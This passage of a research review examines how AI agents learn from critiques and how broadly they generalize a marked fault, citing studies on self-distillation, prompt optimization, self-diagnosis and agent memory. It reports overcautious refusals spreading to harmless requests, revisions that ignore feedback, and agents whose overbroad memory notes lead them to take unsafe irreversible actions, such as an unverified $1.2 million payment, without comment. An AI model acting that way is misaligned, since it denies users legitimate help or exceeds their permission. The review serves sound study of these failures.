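Critiques can also change the training signal for each token. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the model first answers as usual and receives feedback such as an error message. The same model then rereads its answer with the feedback in view and recalculates how probable each token was. The advantage of token yₜ is

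Aₜ = log [π(yₜ | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

where x is the task and f is the feedback. Suppose the model gave the deletion at step 7 a probability of 0.8 at first and 0.1 after reading the critique. Its advantage is ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08. A folder listing whose probability stays at 0.9 gets an advantage of zero.

On competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO and 42.7% for training on successful revisions. Blaming particular tokens accounts for only part of the gain, because the method still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in an attempt the same averaged advantage. Accuracy also varied with the kind of feedback. At an earlier point in training, it was 39.9% with error reports alone, 42.6% with one of the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both.

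The fourth route changes an agent's written instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent on a few tasks and collects its actions, scores and any evaluator comments. A language model uses these to identify which instructions led to the failures, then rewrites those instructions. GEPA keeps the new version only if the agent's average score rises when it repeats the same tasks. Later rewrites start from any version that is the best so far on at least one task, so that an early success doesn't end the search. For the disk-space agent, a rewrite might add "ask before deleting anything the user made".

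With the model Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 54.9 across six kinds of task, compared with 48.9 for GRPO, and used about 3,900 runs per task compared with GRPO's 24,000. GRPO did better on competition mathematics. These results don't show that the diagnoses were right, because GEPA keeps any instruction that raises the score, even one written for the wrong reason. Instructions can also affect a model in ways that have little to do with their meaning. When Agrawal and colleagues searched for harmful instructions instead, they found that adding trivia about honey and dolphins cut a model's accuracy from 76% to 10%. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines related methods that treat a critique as a direction in which to improve the instructions. These methods often worked, but the gradient analogy did not explain why.

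### Is it the reason that helps, or the second try?

A model that does better after a critique might have done better on a second try anyway. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), models that were told only that their answers were wrong went on to solve some mathematics problems they had repeatedly failed. To measure what a critique's explanation adds, an experiment has to hold the number of attempts constant and vary the feedback.

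Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, did this with tasks that require specialist knowledge. They took the requirements that a model's first answer had failed and counted how many its best later answer met. The results cover five models with 30 tasks each:

| What the model saw before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they had failed | 34.4% |
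| A critique by a model without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

A critique from a model that didn't have the grader's criteria was no more useful than starting afresh. The large gain came from telling the model those criteria, which it could not have worked out alone. In programming, a strong model can often work out why its code failed, and a verdict with no explanation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts.

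The critic's knowledge also mattered in correcting Chinese grammar. In *CriticGEC* (2026), critiques from a model trained for this task raised the score from 19.0 to 46.4, while critiques from an untrained model lowered it. Telling the model only that its answer was incorrect made it find slightly more errors, but also change much more text that was already right.

Vague advice can be nearly as useless as no advice. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, gave small programming models another four attempts at problems on which eight earlier attempts had failed. There were 290 combinations of model and problem. The reported differences imply these totals:

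| What the model saw | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 26 |
| The problem and its failed program | 8 |
| The same, with generic advice | 11 |
| The same, with facts from the failed tests | 26 |

The advice and the facts had the same layout and number of points, so the difference between 11 and 26 suggests that the content mattered, though a small additional sample suggested the opposite. But the facts only offset the harm from showing the failed program. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones use feedback better. Hübotter and colleagues' method also gained more over GRPO with larger models, and did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

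*SRPO* (2026) compared reflections on the right problem with reflections taken from other problems. The mismatched reflections had the same format but did not help in competition mathematics or for agents shopping online. One recommended modular arithmetic for a question about the area of a triangle. A wrong diagnosis of the actual failure would be a more demanding test, because it is harder for a model to recognise and ignore than advice about a different problem.

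### Correct and misleading comments on agents' work

In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with agents that read files, run code and write reports. A simulated user gave each piece of work a score and a comment. The agent then did the task seven more times on copies of the original files. A copy of the agent's model, frozen before training, used the score and comment to write a list of grading criteria and then graded the seven attempts. The agent trained on these grades with a version of GRPO, so the comment reached it only through the criteria.

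In one task, the agent had to check whether a program matched its description in a research paper. The criteria written without feedback rewarded answers that found a match. The user's comment made clear that a good answer might report a mismatch. Adding the comment raised the correlation between the grades and the true scores of the seven attempts from −0.50 to 0.92.

This was an unusually good case. Over 100 tasks the average correlation was 0.82 with correct feedback, 0.68 with none and 0.67 with wrong feedback. The researchers also trained agents on 320 tasks with different kinds of feedback and tested them on new tasks:

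| Feedback during training | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 21.3 |
| None | 28.2 |
| Scores without comments | 29.1 |
| Scores with comments, misleading on 80% of tasks | 29.0 |

With normal feedback, an agent reached 32.6 after 300 tasks. Correct comments therefore seem to have helped, while misleading ones left the agent about where it would have been with scores alone. The misleading comments probably did little harm because the model that wrote the criteria could also read the task and its files, and the scores remained correct. An agent that reads a false critique directly has less protection. After all 1,800 tasks, agents scored 41.2 with feedback and 37.4 without it, so most of the improvement over the untrained agent did not depend on what the user said.

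### A correct critique can still penalize the wrong words

Token-level training can also misplace blame. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small mathematics model in three ways. Average accuracy was 19.7% with GRPO, 30.6% when the model reread its answers beside a reference solution, and 35.8% when it reread them beside a step-by-step critique. They tested on only 30 problems and reported each method's best result during training, so the size of the gap between the two rereading methods is uncertain.

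In their analysis of individual tokens, even a completely correct answer received penalties almost throughout when the reference solution was used, because the solution took another route and the model now assigned its wording a higher probability. The critique avoided this by copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting the first wrong one, which concentrated the penalty just after the error. But when the critic wrote that a step was correct without copying it, the tokens in that step received penalties too. So even if a reviewer told the disk-space agent that its first six steps were fine, training might still discourage them.

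The method can also miss the source of a fault. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that comparing probabilities one token at a time can overlook the delayed consequences of early decisions. A critique about the deletion may barely change the probabilities the model assigns to its reading of the date at step 4. This may be one reason token-level training scored only 26.1 on Tan and colleagues' long tasks, while training on whole attempts, graded without user feedback, scored 37.4.

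### False lessons from self-diagnosis

People are often unavailable to write critiques, so many agents diagnose their own failures. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes how this can preserve an error. In one task, the rules forbid paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. The agent tries to do so, and when the system rejects the payment, it concludes that it did things in the wrong order. It stores the advice to reorder the steps and try again, which still includes the forbidden payment. To prevent this, the paper has other models write the lessons and stores a lesson only if all the reviewers approve it.

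*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports false lessons in old logs of Reflexion agents doing household tasks. On 16 of 50 tasks that the agent had failed at least once, its memories mostly repeated themselves. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the right object. One task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. The agent received these instructions again before every attempt, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

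To see whether the memories caused the failures, the researchers erased them before each attempt. The agent then solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try, though the same two had taken seven and eight attempts with its memories. It failed each of the other 14 tasks ten times in a row, so false lessons were not its only problem. Next, the researchers replaced the agent's own diagnosis with a program's list of the actions that had had no effect. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent solved only three tasks. The new prompt also restated the task, which may explain much of the rise. Most of the logs came from GPT-3.5. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, always named the right object but solved only two of the tasks.

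Newer models rarely mistake the task itself, but they often misjudge what went wrong. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,821 agent runs from six kinds of task, including text games, shopping and travel planning. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether each run contained a failure, where it was and what had caused it. Both models correctly judged whether a run contained a failure around 94% of the time, but each answered all three questions correctly for fewer than 30% of the runs.

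The researchers then showed agents a failed run and later put them in a situation where they could make the same kind of mistake. For mistakes made at a single step, the results depended on how well the underlying model had diagnosed the earlier failure:

| Diagnosis of the earlier failure | Mistake avoided later |
|---|---|
| Right step, right reason | 48.5% |
| Right step, wrong reason | 21% |
| Wrong step, or no failure noticed | 39.6% |

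The middle figure is calculated from the published averages, which give 34.6% for all cases where the model found the right step. Finding the right step seems to help only if the model also understands what was wrong with it. An agent that knows step 7 was at fault but blames the deletion command may switch to another command and delete the next draft as well. However, the diagnoses came from separate questions rather than from the lessons the agents had stored. Some kinds of task may also make both misdiagnosis and repetition more likely, so the table doesn't prove that the wrong reason caused the repeated mistakes.

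Self-diagnosis can also assign fault to the step that led to the correction. In one of Zhu and colleagues' household runs, the agent examined a tomato, found that it was still cold and heated it properly. The examination received about a tenth of the penalty for errors in that run.

There is less evidence on whether people diagnose failures better than models do. *TEC* (2026) collected 2,946 reflections by people who had failed to answer a question and were about to try again. Asked who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes", one person realised that they had misread the question and got it right on the second try. Two AI systems failed all five attempts, and two others succeeded only on their fourth and fifth. This example is weak evidence on whether a person or a model writes better critiques for an agent, because it covers a single question and everyone was diagnosing their own mistakes.

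### New wording, same fault

Even a critique that names the right fault may change only superficial details of the next attempt. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that came before them. It classified 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. In one case, GPT-5.2 was instructed to advise on ways to earn extra money and to decline other topics. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. The model failed this requirement five times, because each revision still defended painting and changed only the recommended job, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions.

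Some revisions changed nothing. In programming, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the program that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The reasons for such resistance to feedback are unclear. *Feedback Friction* (2025) ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the material and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly.

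*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small tool-using models were to repeat a command after seeing it fail with an error message. Seeing the failure did not make the command less likely for any tested combination of model and error type, and it could make the command more likely. Most of this increase disappeared when the record showed a different failed command instead, which suggests that the models were partly copying the text in front of them. A critique that quotes the bad command therefore carries some risk for a small model, even if the diagnosis is right.

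Many revisions that addressed all of Yen and colleagues' feedback still failed the task because the model broke a requirement that its earlier answer had met. This happened most often on tasks with many separate requirements. For example, an agent that learns to ask about the user's draft might wait for an answer without freeing any disk space.

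## How broadly should a marked fault be generalized?

Suppose the reviewer marks step 7 of the disk-space run, and the agent understands that deleting the draft was the problem. It still needs a rule for its next task. The table gives four rules that fit the marked step, with what each implies for some new cases:

| New case | Do not delete this draft | Do not delete users' files | Do nothing irreversible without asking | Do not exceed the request |
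|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a photo album without asking | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Emails the user's colleagues, without asking, to tell them to clear a shared drive | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tidies the user's folders and keeps a list for moving everything back | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Deletes old photos after the user agrees | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

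The rules run roughly from narrow on the left to broad on the right. The order is only rough because "do not delete users' files" forbids a deletion the user has approved, while the two broader rules permit it.

Two verdicts are enough to choose among the four rules. The reviewer judges the email first. If they reject it, neither rule about deletion can fully explain the fault, and judging the tidied folders decides between the other two. If they accept it, judging the photo album decides between the two rules about deletion. More examples of the original fault are much less useful. A run in which the agent deletes a second draft without asking, for instance, eliminates only the rule about the first draft.

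An agent that learns too narrow a rule will repeat the fault in a new form. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent that kept adding lessons after its failures. It failed 142 of 500 tasks, and 115 of those failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure. The comparison used descriptions of the errors, so it can't show whether the lessons were too narrow or the agent ignored them.

Too broad a rule wastes the user's time or leaves the work undone. How much that matters depends on the stakes. If a lost file would take the user ten hours to recreate and answering a question takes a minute, the agent should ask before deleting the file whenever there is more than a 1 in 600 chance that the user wants it. Asking is never worthwhile for a cache that the computer can rebuild in five seconds. An agent that is unsure which rule the reviewer had in mind may therefore do best to follow a broader rule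 than the most likely one.

### The size principle

Bayesian models of learning give each candidate rule a prior probability, then multiply it by how probable the rule makes the examples. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, used this approach to explain how people generalize from a few cases. If someone draws examples at random from everything a rule covers, a rule that covers fewer things makes each example more probable:

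P(n examples | rule) = (1 / size of the rule)ⁿ

Under the size principle, violations that all fit a narrow rule favour it over a wider one, and more such violations favour it more strongly. Suppose a narrow rule covers 2 kinds of act, both deletions, and a wide rule covers those and 8 others. Three violations, all deletions, have a probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8 under the narrow rule and (1/10)³ = 1/1,000 under the wide one. The evidence favours the narrow rule by 125 to 1, up from 5 to 1 after one violation. If the reviewer objected to ten kinds of act, it would be a strange coincidence that all three examples were deletions.

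Priors can partly offset this preference for the narrow rule. A learner who initially thought the wide rule was 20 times as likely would still end up favouring the narrow one by about 6 to 1. Priors also keep the learner from settling on "do not delete this draft". That rule fits a single example better than any other rule does because it covers only one act, but its prior is low because reviewers rarely forbid something that can't happen again.

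The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of strong sampling, in which someone draws the examples from the violations of the rule. But reviewers of AI agents usually mark whatever faults the agent commits, and the faults of an agent that cleans disks will mostly be deletions, whichever rule the reviewer has in mind. If deletions make up 80% of its violations of the wide rule, three deletions in a row favour the narrow rule by only (1/0.8)³, or about 2 to 1. If deletions are the only violations it can commit, the three examples favour neither rule.

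People seem to be partly aware of this. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow the size principle more often when strong sampling is explicit, but even then not consistently.

### Inferring moral rules from violations

Many moral rules forbid doing something but not allowing it to happen. "Don't steal" forbids theft but doesn't require anyone to stop a thief. Some psychologists attribute such distinctions to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed that the size principle could explain them. The acts that produce an outcome are a subset of the acts that either produce it or let it continue. If every violation a child hears about involves somebody producing the outcome, the child should infer the narrower rule.

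In their experiments, people learned unfamiliar rules from sample violations. After seeing just one violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, participants inferred that the rule prohibited only causing that outcome. By the same reasoning, an agent that learns from step 7 not to delete drafts might not conclude that it should warn the user when another program is about to delete one.

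However, one violation is weak evidence under the size principle. If allowing an outcome is as common as causing it, the wider rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, so a single example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Participants must already have had a strong expectation, which might be innate.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, argue that people could instead have learned this bias. Most rules they encounter are about what people do, so they come to expect the same of new ones. In one study, participants first learned either three rules that forbade both causing and allowing an outcome, or three that forbade only causing it. Those who had learned the broader rules were more likely to think a new rule was broad too. Three broad rules also had more effect than one. These results show that experience can shift the expectation,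 but not that experience created it, since the participants had already spent a lifetime learning rules.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied a different kind of breadth, namely which people a rule applies to. In their study, 480 adults saw members of unfamiliar groups break a new rule. The adults used the statistical evidence to judge whether the rule applied to only one group or to everyone, as the theory predicts. Seven- and eight-year-olds also used this evidence, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone. But both adults and children judged that the rule applied to everyone more often than a model with neutral priors predicted, so the preference for narrow rules is not universal.

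How broadly a learner generalizes a marked fault also depends on the learner's default for acts that nobody has mentioned. In *Rational rules*, Nichols discusses a principle of liberty, according to which anything not expressly forbidden is permitted. A learner who holds this principle will generalize the fault less broadly than one who assumes that unfamiliar acts need permission.

### Why the example cannot fix the level

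The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that examples alone never determine a generalization. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but only the second implies that emeralds first examined after that date are blue. Similarly, a reviewer's marks from 2026 fit both "never delete users' files" and "never delete users' files until the end of 2026, and never send email after that".

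Goodman pointed out that whether a predicate's definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date, green afterwards) would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" isn't a reason to reject it. His solution was that people generalize with entrenched predicates, meaning those that have featured in many past predictions. Entrenchment excludes the rule that changes at the end of 2026, but it doesn't determine which rung of the ladder is right, because "draft", "file" and "irreversible" are all ordinary terms.

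The size principle also depends on the learner's vocabulary. If a learner divides the two kinds of deletion into ten by file format, the narrow rule covers 10 kinds of act and the wide rule covers 18. The same three violations then favour the narrow rule by only about 6 to 1 (1.8³) instead of 125 to 1.

Judges in common-law countries face a version of this problem, because an earlier court's decision binds them but how broadly it applies is open to dispute. Arthur Goodhart argued in *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (1930) that the binding principle lies in the decision together with the facts the judge treated as material. "It is by his choice of the material facts that the judge creates law", he wrote. If a court gives no opinion, Goodhart would treat every fact as material unless it is plainly irrelevant, which produces a much narrower principle. A learner given only the label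 "bad" might cautiously do the same.

Lawyers can't simply take the rule of a case from the judge's opinion. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* gives four reasons: the opinion may contain no rule, the rule may be too wide, it may be too narrow, or several appeal judges may have given unrelated rules. A reviewer's critique can go wrong in the same ways. For example, "You did not ask" is too wide if the reviewer doesn't object to emptying caches without permission.

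Choosing the material facts doesn't settle the breadth either, because one can describe each fact more or less generally. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in an opaque bottle of ginger beer, and the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care. Julius Stone, a critic of Goodhart, observed that the snail could count as a dead snail, any snail, any noxious foreign body or any noxious element, and the bottle as a bottle of ginger beer, a container of goods for human consumption or any object. Those descriptions alone give twelve possible rules. Later cases narrowed them down. In 1935 the Privy Council applied the decision to woollen underwear that had given its wearer dermatitis, which eliminated every rule limited to food and drink.

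Courts can't just agree to use the narrowest description, because sometimes no description is the narrowest. Justice Antonin Scalia proposed a rule like this in *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), a US Supreme Court case about whether tradition protected the parental rights of a man who had fathered a child with another man's wife. Scalia would have consulted the most specific tradition that applied. The legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Michael Dorf objected that there is no single scale of specificity. One description can specify that the affair was adulterous and another that the father had formed a relationship with the child, and neither is narrower than the other. The ladder has the same problem, since "do not delete users' files" and "do nothing irreversible without asking" each forbid something that the other permits.

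### Feedback and refusals that spread too far

Language models also have to decide where a correction applies. In *RLVF* (2024), Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which shouldn't affect other emails. They tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B, a small model. Putting the feedback in the prompt, with an instruction to apply it only where relevant, also changed the model's answers to unrelated requests.

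Their remedy, C3PO, trains the model on three kinds of request that GPT-4 or an existing dataset supplies. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, they are:

- **Relevant requests**, such as writing a queue in Python. The model revises its answer to follow the feedback, and training prefers the revision to the original.
- **Near-scope requests**, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. Training keeps the model's original answer.
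- **Unrelated requests**, such as when the Haitian revolution began. Training keeps the original answer here too.

The near-scope requests resemble the relevant ones but lie just outside the rule, so they show the model where to stop. Scores in the table measure how much the feedback changed the answers, with 1 as the maximum:

| Method | Where the feedback applies | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
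| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| DPO on relevant requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Asking the model to reason first made it ignore the feedback more often in every case. C3PO made the model follow the feedback somewhat less, but it reduced unwanted changes by much more. The right-hand column counts changes in either direction, so random variation between answers probably inflates its numbers.

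Safety training can also produce a rule that is too broad by attaching the prohibition to wording. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to explain "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program. Generalizing from "draft" to "file" at least follows a plausible reason for the reviewer's objection, but refusing because of the word "kill" does not.

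Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced some of these refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For instance, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains "can you help me" and "create a video". The researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from such requests. They then trained an open model, Llama-3-8B with its original refusals removed, to refuse the harmful versions. Training raised its refusal rate on the harmless versions from 4% to 100%. Mixing in ordinary harmless requests reduced this to 71%. The refusal rate fell to 45% for paraphrases that kept only the general idea, so similarity to the training requests mattered.

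The best remedy was again a set of examples close to the boundary. The researchers trained the model to answer 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones, and compared this with training on about 22,000 general-purpose requests. Averaged over five sets of harmless questions, the refusal rate was 29% with the matched requests and 90% with the general ones, compared with 6.5% before training. With the matched requests, however, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 0.5% to 4.4%. The model trained with the general requests refused 96% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, so this safety training was unusually crude, and the results are weak evidence of how often leading models refuse. Tool-using agents may have a related weakness, since *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that warning language can affect how cautiously they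 behave.

### The lessons agents write for themselves

Agents that keep notes between tasks choose how general to make each one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, had agents learn only from failed tasks and then inspected the lessons by hand. Depending on the model and task, between 19.5% and 35.1% of the updates had lost a condition or were stated with more certainty than the evidence allowed. For example, "Go back before a new search" had become "always go back from a results page".

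Other lessons were too narrow. When the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified as correct, agents recovered slightly more of the tasks they had originally failed. But in four of the five settings, these agents did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons, because the lessons were tied to particular steps of the original task. Learning from successful runs helped much more with new tasks. A failure can show that one action was wrong without showing what would have worked, which limits the usefulness of any rule drawn from it.

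Repeatedly rewriting notes makes generalization worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a sequence of fifteen science tasks. Overgeneralized lessons accumulated about five times as fast in a memory that combined all the tasks so far as in one written afresh for each task. After a run of very similar problems, the lessons were instead too narrow, and agents still solved exact repetitions but failed on simple variations. In a separate test on visual puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 43% when it had to keep rewriting its lessons and 77% when it kept the original records.

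*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how broadly agents generalize from a user's complaint. The agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. When the user complained about being asked, the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers rated instructions and notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, by an average of two levels.

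The agents then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a payment configuration that would send $1.2 million to an unverified account. It raised the problem in all ten attempts without a note, but made the change without comment in all ten attempts with one. Across 100 everyday scenarios, the note increased Sonnet's rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to 79%. Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from about 1% to 5%.

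A complaint about an earlier failure affected even the stronger model. Users described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let their errors through, and the agents wrote notes about giving stricter criticism. Claude Fable 5 then reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, and Sonnet 5 in 65%. Without notes, no model did so in more than 4%. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to lie outside the scope of the original conversations, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

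Sometimes a fault should not be generalized at all, because the failure was bad luck. In *Lessons from Luck* (2026), Nakayashiki had eleven models write lessons about runs in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. When a fresh session of the same model read the lesson, it chose the less reliable tool for the next run 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note. Both kinds of session had the full record of each tool's reliability. Five of the eleven models showed little or no effect. The 11.6% rate fell to 3.1% when the writing instruction was the same after successes and failures and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change.

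*After the Fix* (2026) treats whether it would help to write the conditions into the lesson as an open question. Results from Liang and colleagues suggest that careful wording may not be enough. Notes that they rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. Agents also overgeneralized from unedited transcripts of the original conversation, so some of the broadening happens when agents read a memory.

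Another option is to control when the agent sees a lesson. *Sentry* (2026) reports that keeping lessons about particular failures permanently in view did more harm when the failure was absent than good when it occurred. Showing the same lessons only after the failure appeared worked better. This suits failures the agent can recover from, but a warning about deleting drafts has to come before the deletion.

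Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, test each lesson before the agent may keep it. The lesson has to state when it applies, and the agent tries it out on three sets of tasks:

- 8 tasks on which the lesson should help, to check that it isn't too narrow;
- 16 tasks designed to expose overgeneralization, including some that look similar but don't call for the lesson;
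- 16 tasks that the agent could already do.

If a lesson helps with the first set but does harm elsewhere, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again. In one run it kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Harmful lessons made up 3.6% of those it kept, and 10.6% when the researchers left out the tests for overgeneralization. Without the narrowing step, success on a set of web tasks fell from 39.8% to 37.1%, so some harmful lessons were sound rules stated too broadly.

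For the disk-space agent, such a system could try the rule "ask before deleting anything" on a task that involves only caches, where the questions would annoy the user. But the method needs a program that can check each result, and it is easier to check whether a file survived than whether a question was worth asking.
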